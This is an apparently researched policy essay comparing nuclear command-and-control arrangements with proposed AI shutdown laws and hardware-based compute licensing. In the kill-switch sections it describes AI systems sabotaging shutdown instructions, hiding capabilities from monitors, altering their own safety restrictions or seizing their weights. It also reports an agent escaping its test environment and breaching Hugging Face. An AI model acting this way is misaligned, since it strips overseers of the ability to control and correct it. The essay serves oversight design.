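Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would explode far from cities. Eisenhower thought the decision to use them was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

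Eisenhower put other limits on commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that the authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass it down, for example to the general who led the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. Before the Strategic Air Command could retaliate, its commander had to authenticate the attack by a set procedure and find that he could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

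The fourth case in the table was the loosest, because the assault did not have to be nuclear. If Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. He would also have decided for himself when further attempts to telephone Washington put his command at risk.

Bundy had warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand. By January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had also turned against them, because a commander could mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet a year later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated version, presumably because nobody had a better plan for who would act if Washington were destroyed.

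The orders for retaliation were cruder than Bundy's summary suggests. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) published the notes of a White House meeting on October 14, 1968. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The next day Johnson approved new orders that allowed a limited response against one country and called for a conventional reply to a conventional attack.

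Bundy's 1964 page does not mention China. The orders may have changed in the meantime, but if they had not, the president had been relying on a summary that left out a nuclear war with a second country.

Bruce Blair's research indicates that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. Whether any of it survives is not public.

### Britain's sealed letters

A British prime minister decides in advance what the country's missile submarines should do if no one can send them an order. According to Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019), each new prime minister is briefed on the options and then writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine. Only the sitting prime minister knows what the letters contain. In a crisis, the prime minister can also name Nuclear Deputies, who take over the decision if the prime minister dies. The letters apply if an attack has killed the deputies too, or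 destroyed the means of sending an order.

Forces News reports that the letters are identical and kept in a safe inside another safe. It lists the possible instructions as retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgment, or joining American or Australian command. This list comes from press reports, and no official document confirms it. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, the Ministry of Defence said it held no information on the options, according to *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026). The ministry said in 2015 that letters are kept only until new ones replace them. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* adds that the old ones are destroyed unopened.

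A captain cannot open the letter just because a message fails to arrive. Gower describes a long, exhaustive, multi-stage process, which reportedly includes listening for radio transmissions. The captain of a hidden submarine has time to wait, unlike an air defense commander with bombers overhead. But only the crew's discipline ensures that they follow the process.

The prime minister has to decide without knowing who will attack, why, or who will be left alive. Nobody else can review the decision, since even cabinet colleagues don't know what it is. A letter that told the captain to use his own judgment would leave the decision to an officer who had been underwater for weeks and might know very little about the war.

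### The people in Perimeter

The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s, during the dispute over new missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders began to fear a strike aimed at them. Their backup launch system, Perimeter, was partly a response to that fear.

The leaders must issue a preliminary command before anyone can use Perimeter in their absence. Podvig writes that this command, which connects the lines for a launch order, also authorizes a reserve command post to issue one. The post's operators must then confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. It is unknown how much freedom the operators would have at that point.

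Many accounts of the Soviet "Dead Hand" leave out its operators. RAND, for example, describes a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, and treats a false indication of attack in it as one possible route to accidental nuclear war. The best evidence for a fully automatic system comes from General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces. In December 1992 he told an American interviewer that a system already in place would launch all the remaining missiles when its sensors detected light, radioactivity and excess pressure. He said that nobody would need to push a button, but that the system was switched on only in a crisis. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

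Nine months later the same interviewer spoke to Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer whose team had designed the automatic trigger. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*, he said that Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized".

A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. He would probably not have written this if such a system had been in service. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006) reproduces the passage and denies that Perimeter ever had an automatic response. Podvig concludes the same from the Soviet documents, so someone in the chain of command would still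 have had to assess the situation and decide whether to retaliate.

The leaders leave the final decision to a few people in a bunker, whose main evidence would be sensor readings and dead telephone lines. In return, the leaders have less reason to hurry. A leader who doubts a radar warning can send the preliminary command and wait, because killing him would not necessarily prevent retaliation.

### What allies and legislators did not know

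Officially, the decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to a president, a prime minister or the Soviet leadership. The rules used in practice let other people decide under specified conditions, and almost nobody outside the command system knew this.

US President Lyndon Johnson publicly denied predelegation after his election opponent, Barry Goldwater, raised the subject. On September 16, 1964, he said in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", and advised him to acknowledge that instructions existed for very special contingencies. Four days after the warning, the two men discussed repeating the Seattle statement, according to the catalogue entry for the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 5692, sound recording, LBJ and McGeorge Bundy*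 (1964). The National Security Archive found that Johnson never corrected the record. Historians did not begin writing about predelegation until the early 1980s.

Secrecy also weakened deterrence, because a backup discourages an enemy from attacking the leadership only if the enemy knows about it. Belyakov therefore wanted the Soviet Union to notify its adversary when the automatic system was switched on. Britain gets this benefit because the letters' existence is public and only their contents are secret.

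In June 1958 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which would then try to restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by letting only six or seven commanders read them and making each certify that he had shown them to nobody.

Dulles's fear shows how much the allies could have done with the information. When they agreed on the Athens guidelines in May 1962, they were bargaining over when Washington would consult them. General Norstad, who was also the American commander in Europe, already had authority to answer a major conventional assault with nuclear weapons if he could not reach the president. The allies did not know this, so they overestimated what a promise of consultation was worth in the worst case and did not realize they could also bargain over the wording of Norstad's instructions.

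An ally with a written agreement was better placed than one with only a president's private assurance, which a commander might never have heard of. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the Office of the Historian, required the commander to comply with international agreements, "if any", when retaliating from friendly foreign territory. From 1968 commanders also received a summary of these agreements. Italy's consent notes of 1962, for example, gave a commander a rule he could look up.

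Legislators can make the same mistake as allies. A law that attaches conditions to a president's order may not affect a standing instruction to commanders. The legislators would think they had added a second person to every first strike, when they had added one only to those ordered by the president.

### Four ways to handle an absence

Every exception gives someone a reason to create the emergency that triggers it. Under the American orders in force before October 1968, a third country that killed the president with a single bomb might have provoked a full American attack on two uninvolved countries. Designers of any shared arrangement have four basic choices, which they can combine.

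**Naming successors** keeps the arrangement working and leaves the decision to someone with recognized authority. But the next in line gains from isolating the person above, as the plotters did with Gorbachev in 1991. Two people may also both believe they are in charge. According to the notes of Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs in March 1964, the power would pass from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara, but there was no vice president at the time, and the speaker of the House was next in line by law. The conditions for transferring authority need as much care as the list of successors. Gower says that Britain's deputies make the decision if the prime minister dies, which leaves open what happens if the prime minister is captured.

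An assessor should ask for the signed list of successors, the rule for changing it and the definition of "unavailable". The list should also name replacements for the successors. By 1968 the American instructions covered how "personal authority" would pass on if a commander was himself out of action. Sharing the secret among six or seven men had earlier made this difficult. Records of drills will show whether each successor knew about the role and could prove their identity.

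**A lower threshold in emergencies.** Suppose a rule normally requires three of five officials to agree, but only two in an emergency. Two officials who want to act can then avoid having to persuade a third by producing an emergency. If they can also declare the emergency themselves, two officials are always enough. Eisenhower had a better idea, which was to permit only smaller actions when less consent was required. An outsider could still provoke a smaller action, but would gain less from it.

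An assessor should review the records of all past declarations of emergency, including those made in exercises, to see the evidence for each, who made it and when it ended. The assessor should also compare what the officials did under the lower threshold with what the emergency required. If declarations tend to follow a refusal by the third official, the others are using the exception to bypass that official.

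**A time limit** passes authority to the next holder after a set period of silence. An adversary who knows the period knows how long to jam communications, and an insider can get the same result by withholding messages or tampering with a clock. A longer limit makes both attacks harder but leaves the system idle for longer. Requiring positive evidence as well as silence is safer, and the Soviet designers did this by making the reserve post confirm explosions. American commanders' authority ended when contact returned, and a designer should copy that rule.

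An assessor needs the record of ordinary communication failures to judge how much silence to allow before authority transfers. In Britain, an organization outside the chain of command analyzes every submarine patrol and records the percentage of time that communications were available. But over a 90-day patrol, 99.9 percent availability allows about two hours of silence, which could be one long gap or hundreds of short ones. If the limit were an hour, the single long gap would transfer authority by accident. The assessor should therefore ask for the longest gap and its cause.

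One option is to let the system stop when a key holder cannot be reached. No one inherits the missing person's authority, so nobody can gain it by creating an emergency. A compute scheme works this way if it treats a missed signature as a refusal. However, an adversary can stop the system by removing or isolating one necessary person, and a participant can veto an action by not answering the telephone, without having to defend the decision. This is usually unacceptable for a nuclear deterrent, but it is much easier to accept where a stoppage costs money and the action can wait.

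Repeated stoppages also tempt operators to keep a spare key. An assessor should ask for an inventory of every copy of each key, including recovery copies and those in sealed envelopes, and compare the system's activity log with the key holders' travel and sick leave records. If the system ran on a day when a necessary key holder was out of reach, someone else can use that person's key.

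## Permission to start compared with power to stop

A nuclear key gives its holder the authority to enable a rare act. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so on an ordinary day the key stays in its safe. An officer who holds one can finish a career without ever being asked to use it, and so without ever having to refuse.

AI chips run day and night, so if they need regular permission to keep running, a key holder who does nothing interrupts work in progress, and customers notice almost at once. Like nuclear use control, this is formally an authority to enable, but it puts the key holder in a very different position.

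### What it costs to refuse

Suppose a data center needs fresh signatures every week, as in a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. If a good reason to refuse comes up once in ten years, each signer will have signed roughly 520 times before it does. Most people would have stopped reading the paperwork long before then, or would have written a script to sign for them.

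Refusing is also expensive. If the center had, for example, 100,000 chips that rent for two dollars an hour each, an outage would cost $4.8 million a day in rent alone, and the customers may lose much more. A holder with a vague worry has to weigh it against a loss that begins immediately, while a launch officer in peacetime loses nothing by refusing over the same worry.

The burden of persuasion also shifts, because a holder who wants to stop a data center has to convince everyone else, whereas someone who wants to fire a missile has to convince the key holders. Holders also gain bargaining power because others need their signatures every week. A government could threaten to withhold its signature over a trade dispute unrelated to safety.

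Once a holder signs automatically, nobody decides each week whether the chips should run. They run unless somebody steps in, so the power to start them has in practice become a power to stop them. The Strategic Air Command did much the same by keeping the Minuteman enabling code inside the launch centers until 1977. Automatic signing still has some value, because the chips will stop if someone steals them or destroys the signing equipment.

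The power to stop has the opposite weakness. Its holder must notice a problem, decide that it is serious and act, and an unnecessary shutdown is much more visible than a disaster that a shutdown prevented. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a switch, even where building one is trivial. Shutting down a system has competitive and operational costs, so a company that owns a switch has reasons to wait.

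| | Nuclear launch key | Weekly permission for AI chips | Shutdown order for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the holder does nothing | The weapon stays unused | The chips stop | The system keeps running |
| Cost of wrongly stopping | None in peacetime, perhaps a failure to retaliate in war | An immediate outage | An immediate outage |
| Cost of wrongly letting it go ahead | Possibly nuclear war | A dangerous system runs for up to another week | A dangerous system runs until someone acts |
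| Likely bad habit | Obeying any order that looks genuine | Signing without checking | Waiting for more evidence |

Starting a very large training run resembles a missile launch more than keeping a deployed model running does. A developer starts few such runs, can usually wait a few weeks for a decision, and has no customers relying on the result yet. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so the main loss from stopping halfway is time. Requiring permission therefore makes most sense at the start of training and least sense for a model that hospitals and banks already use.

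### Votes and inhibits in a Minuteman squadron

Minuteman launch crews have both kinds of power. The system's early designers worried mostly about accidental or unauthorized launches. The Fletcher Committee's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) recommended equipment that would keep every missile disabled until an enable order arrived, independently of the network that carried the launch commands. The committee also wanted a study of how crews would respond to repeated false alarms, a problem familiar to anyone who regularly has to sign or veto.

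Today a crew first enables the missile, a step that an Air Force officer compared to cocking a pistol in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. When the crew's two officers turn their keys, they send the missile one launch vote. A second vote must come from another crew. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, that crew can be in another launch control center or an airborne command center.

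A single center can inhibit a launch. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two centers must be able to monitor and inhibit each missile, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized enable or launch command must start inhibiting immediately.

The thresholds differ because nobody can recall a missile launched in error, whereas a mistaken inhibit delays a launch that the other crews can still carry out. Wiese explains that if one center tries to inhibit an authorized launch, several others acting together can override it. Without that rule, one saboteur or captured center could have disabled the squadron.

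When only one launch vote arrives, Air Force rules require a timer of at least 30 minutes, so that the other centers have time to notice the vote and inhibit it. The rules do not specify what happens when the timer runs out, but the delay makes sense only if the missile would then launch, presumably because a war might leave just one center in operation. An officer told Wiese that one crew can't launch by itself, but that seems to be true only while another crew is there to object. The timer was once much longer on some missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set a minimum of 30 minutes for one Minuteman system and six hours for another.

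So once one crew votes to launch, the other crews' silence allows the launch instead of preventing it. An AI scheme could work the same way, with full approval starting a training run at once and partial approval starting it after a delay during which any holder could object. The objectors would have to be awake and watching, though, which the Air Force does not take for granted. If only one center can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, no other crew can stop it from launching. Its crew must normally erase the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the inhibit code, and both officers must stay awake.

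### Where an inhibit command fails

An inhibit command works only if it reaches the missile. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that on October 23, 2010, a control center at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the disruption affected all five of the squadron's centers. A part had probably failed, putting the signals that check on each missile out of step until they jammed the system.

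The outage lasted longer than the minimum timer on a lone vote, so a crew could not have relied on its inhibit command that day. But the same jam would probably also have blocked a launch command from any of the centers, and the Air Force said the public was never in danger. Under the safety rules, if a missile can't respond to an inhibit command and has not already dropped into a mode that prevents launch, someone has to go to the silo and lock its safety switch by hand or insert safing pins.

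Some stop commands also expire. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual on an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been met and one more fault could start a countdown. The crew was to calibrate the missile, which would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, by Blair's account, the Strategic Air Command could only send a security team to park its truck on the silo lid, in the hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. He writes that teams parked trucks on silo lids for this reason several times during the Cold War.

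An inhibit also does not protect against two crews who vote together without authority, because a second vote leaves the other centers almost no time to react.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Most of the American proposals of 2026 would create a power to stop. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. At the end of November it was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

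The bill would apply to a company if developing its AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, it offers the system to others, and it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

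The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
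- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The order must be proportionate to the incident and can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

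These penalties would matter less to companies with more revenue. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would lose more revenue by shutting the system down than it would pay in fines for refusing. The secretary could still ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which is probably the more serious threat to a large developer.

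The reporting deadline is a bigger problem for an emergency power. Minuteman crews watch their missiles continuously and must inhibit a launch at the first sign of an unauthorized command, but the secretary might not hear of an incident until 15 days after the company did. A designer should require a report of an ongoing incident within hours and keep the 15-day deadline for the full account.

The bill might also not have covered the incident that its sponsors cite. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to this breach. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even if an agent that has escaped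 its test environment is arguably no longer in a test, an unreleased model earns no revenue, so it would still fall short of the revenue requirement unless the secretary used the power to change the definitions by rule.

### Sorting the other proposals

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asks experts to consider an emergency shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It does not yet require one, and nobody has settled who could order a shutdown. Newsom named four advisers on September 23, and the ideas before them include making companies develop a shutoff and placing independent verifiers inside those companies, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts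 to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government act earlier, by blocking risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the government could object during that time, the wait would work like the timer on a lone Minuteman vote. If developers instead needed government approval when the wait ended, the government would have the authority to enable the work.

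The British government has rejected a kill switch. A purely British one would have limited reach anyway, because it could at most cut off users in Britain from a model running on servers abroad.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a true authority to enable. Each data-center chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop without it. That is 525,600 messages a year, so a machine would have to send them. The officials' job would be to decide when to switch that machine off. They would therefore hold an authority to halt, but with a safer default, because the chips would stop whenever the messages did.

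| Proposal | Type of power | If the authorities do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Halt a deployed system | It keeps running |
| California's shutoff, under study | Halt, with the decision-maker still open | It keeps running |
| Amodei's power to block training | Probably halt, exercised before or during training | Training goes ahead |
| Nitzberg's message every minute | Enable, renewed by machine | The chips stop if the machine stops too |

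### Who decides, and what goes dark

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer than California's order because it names the person who decides, but it gives a great deal of power to one political appointee, who would also hear the first appeal against their own order. The bill requires a report to Congress and allows court review, which would discourage a shutdown meant to punish an unfriendly company. But a company that won in court months later might already have lost its customers.

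Supporters of the bill can reply that officials already shut models down using less suitable laws, and that if this is going to happen anyway, a law with stated triggers and an appeal is better than improvisation. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities.

Deciding what to shut off is harder. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, explains that an official could act on a single chip, a whole data center, a network address or a user's account, and that a different company may control each. Blocking an account may be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several companies to act together, but the bill's orders go only to the company responsible for the system. Vermeer thinks stopping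 AI on a global scale would be almost impossible, but that local measures could have handled the incidents so far. Where the company controls the servers, someone can "literally unplug a cable".

A broad shutdown also harms people who did nothing wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI switches to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants, but refinery engineers design a safe way for the plant to stop, while a hospital whose scheduling depends on a model may have no such fallback. The bill requires the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider graduated measures, including slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version is a good option if that version still works and can handle the load, which an assessor should ask to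 see in a drill.

The bill also requires companies to preserve the model's weights, so they could restart a system stopped by mistake. Since a mistaken stop is costly but mostly reversible, it is reasonable to let one official order it, much as one Minuteman center can inhibit a launch. The bill is weaker on how a stop ends, because it sets no expiry date for an order and, apart from the appeals, gives no procedure for lifting one.

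### Consulting compared with getting consent

Before determining that an incident has occurred, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. But the secretary alone would decide, and could order a shutdown even if both officials objected or refuse one even if both wanted it. NATO's promises to consult allies likewise never gave them a vote.

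Consultation can still improve the decision. The director of national intelligence might know that a foreign government had caused the incident, and the commerce secretary might know which industries would lose service. But the bill does not require the secretary to wait for an answer or record the advice. The report to Congress has to cover the determination, the actions ordered and the company, but need not mention that a consulted official disagreed. Adding any dissent to that report would take almost no effort and make the advice harder to ignore.

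Requiring consent from all three parties would be a mistake for an emergency stop, since any one of them could keep a dangerous system running by staying silent. The same requirement would be a safeguard for starting a risky training run, because the run could not begin until all three agreed. A duty to consult would offer little protection against starting such a run, since the developer or official who wants to go ahead could hear objections and proceed anyway.

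A shutdown law could let the secretary stop a system alone for, say, 72 hours, then require someone else's agreement to keep it off. Under the present text, the shutdown stays in force if the secretary ignores an appeal. With a time limit, it would end unless the secretary made the case for continuing it. That case should be easy to make if the system was still dangerous after three days.

Choosing the second person is as hard for a shutdown as for a nuclear first strike, because the president can dismiss all three officials. If the fear is that a president will use shutdowns against companies that fall out of favor, the second person should be a judge.

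## Building shared authorization into AI chips

Under compute authorization, AI chips run at full capacity only with valid permission from designated parties. The chip has to verify that a permission is genuine, track how much of it is left and stop when it runs out. Engineers know how to do all of this, but it is harder to protect the check from the chip's owner and to decide who gives the permission.

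### Checking a license

The permission, usually called a license, is a short message with a digital signature. The authorizer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature specific to that message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce a new one. The chip stores only the public key, so an owner who read everything on it would learn nothing that helps forge a license.

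Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out an early version called offline licensing, because the chip needs no live connection to a regulator. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses this sequence:

1. The chip switches on with a usage allowance of zero, so it can't yet do any useful work.
2. It generates a fresh random number, which the owner sends to the authorizer.
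3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The owner passes the license back to the chip, over a network or on a storage device that someone carries in.
5. The chip checks the signature and the number. If both are right, it adds a set amount of computing to the allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until it gets another license.

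The random number keeps the owner from using a license twice. At 128 bits, a chip will practically never repeat a number. A license is therefore safer to hand out than the code to a permissive action link, which keeps working until someone changes it. The 2024 design relied mainly on serial numbers. Each license named one chip and had a higher serial number than the last one used, which prevents reuse only if the owner cannot restore the chip's memory to an earlier state.

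Petrie's sample license from 2024 allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in a little under a week. The size of the budget determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. A month's budget would save the owner some paperwork, but a dangerous training run could continue for up to a month after the authorizer changed its mind.

Under the 2024 design, a chip loses the rest of its current license when it is switched off, but unstarted licenses remain valid. Owners could therefore collect licenses while approval was easy to get and use them after approval stopped. Petrie suggested that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licenses with both a budget and an expiry date. The expiry date limits hoarding but requires a clock that the owner cannot set back.

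A chip could slow down when its license expires instead of shutting off. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system. The strongest restriction they selected cut performance by about 80 percent. They object to full shutdown because it also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. If a training run slowed as much as their test workloads did, three months of training would take fifteen. A deployed model would still answer users, but more slowly.

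### Three places to put the lock

The 2024 design puts the check in firmware, the basic software that a chip loads when it starts. This is the quickest approach because an update could also reach chips that customers already own. Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop.

*Embedded Off-Switches* instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across a new chip. Each block runs its own license check and controls some small but essential operation. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An unauthorized user would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

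*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can inspect everything that goes in or out. This processor could require a license for very large training runs but not for smaller jobs. If a license lapsed, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always permits small clusters or workloads that authorities have signed as safe. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in this ruleset later, and a model that looked safe when authorities signed it may turn out not to be.

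| | Firmware licensing | Embedded security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the check | Existing firmware | Thousands of circuits across the chip | A separate processor sealed in with the chip |
| What a license covers | Any use of the chip | Any use, perhaps chosen workloads later | Any use, or only chosen actions |
| Who can change the list of signers | The manufacturer, with new firmware | Nobody, once the chip exists | Whoever has the right to sign rule updates |
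| Main weakness | Weak against physical attack | Needs new chips, and flaws are hard to repair | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

The third row matters most for shared control. In the firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Even if five governments held license keys, the manufacturer could therefore override them all with its own key. The embedded blocks remove that power because their public keys are hardwired. But a hardwired key can't be removed from the chip if a thief copies the signer's private key or the signing organization closes. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys.

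All three designs have to account for owners who tamper with the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the longer a chip stays in service, the more time adversaries have to get past its protections. Designers should assume that some locks will fail and make sure that a few failures don't matter much. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends hardware that reveals tampering to inspectors, because no one can promise hardware that can't be defeated.

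### What exists now

Some of the components needed for shared authorization are already on the market. According to Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, the H100 will not start with firmware that fails an authenticity check and can block a return to older versions. It also has counters that track how many operations it performs. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and software can access them, so they are a weak basis for a license budget.

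The remaining parts exist only as designs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance* rated secure on-chip metering as requiring research and development, its category for plausible ideas without a working prototype. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips will also keep running for years without any lock.

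Checking where a chip is located is much closer to use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says working prototypes run on H100s. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

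The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills that Congress may add to its annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Even if the act passes, it may not change the chips, because the version that a House committee approved in March also counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

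A location check can reveal that someone has smuggled a chip, but it doesn't stop the chip from running. Foster earlier planned a bill that would keep chips from starting up without a proper export license, Reuters reported. That would create an authority to enable chips, but only the United States would hold it.

### Requiring several signatures

A k-of-n signature is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders sign. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can approve a license and the other two cannot stop them. The chip can store five public keys and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, each holder can have a share of a single key, and any three can together produce one ordinary signature without anyone ever having the whole key. In both cases, signing does not reveal any holder's key or share, and the holders must agree again for the next license.

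Petrie first suggested multiple signatures as protection against theft. If the chip requires two-thirds of a group of regulators to sign, a thief who steals one key cannot issue licenses. Multiple signatures can also serve to share political power, and the number required, *k*, then determines who has a veto. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions licenses that need a signature from any one of a set of governments, a majority or all of them. If one signature is enough, each government can keep its own chips running and none can stop another's. If all must sign, any one government can stop everyone's chips.

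The chip can count keys but can't verify that different people control them. If three agencies let the same contractor run their signing computers, the contractor can sign for all three.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes putting a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but only if liability rules prove too weak. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received all three required signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with a military. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the signers could not authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

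The goal was to be able to cut the world's total available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical time, so that humanity could prepare. The cut would come from stopping industrial hardware, not from slowing every chip, so laptops and other consumer devices would keep working. Buterin accepted that some computing would continue, because stopping it all would mean putting kill switches in people's laptops and forcing small countries to take part.

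Governments could use the lock to cut the world's computing power by 90 percent only if hardware with the lock provided at least 90 percent of it. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. Suppose all computing power grew at this rate, every new chip had the lock from a certain day and nobody scrapped the old ones. Chips without the lock would provide half of the total after ten months, a tenth after about 33 months and a hundredth after about five and a half years. Governments would therefore have to require the lock nearly three years before they might need it.

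Buterin gives several reasons for the design:

- If AI systems close to superintelligence showed signs of causing a catastrophe, people would want to slow down, and until then the mechanism would cost developers little.
- The quality of AI has depended on computing power through several generations of the technology, so cutting that power should still work if methods change.
- Having to go online every week would be so annoying that few people would want to extend the scheme to consumer devices.
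- Inspectors could verify it with random checks.
- Because the lock would be in the hardware and one approval would cover every device, it would be hard to exempt anyone.

The last point matters to Buterin because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI disaster and expects governments to exempt their own from any safety law. He would also rather limit everyone equally than have the United States win the AI race and then force limits on China.

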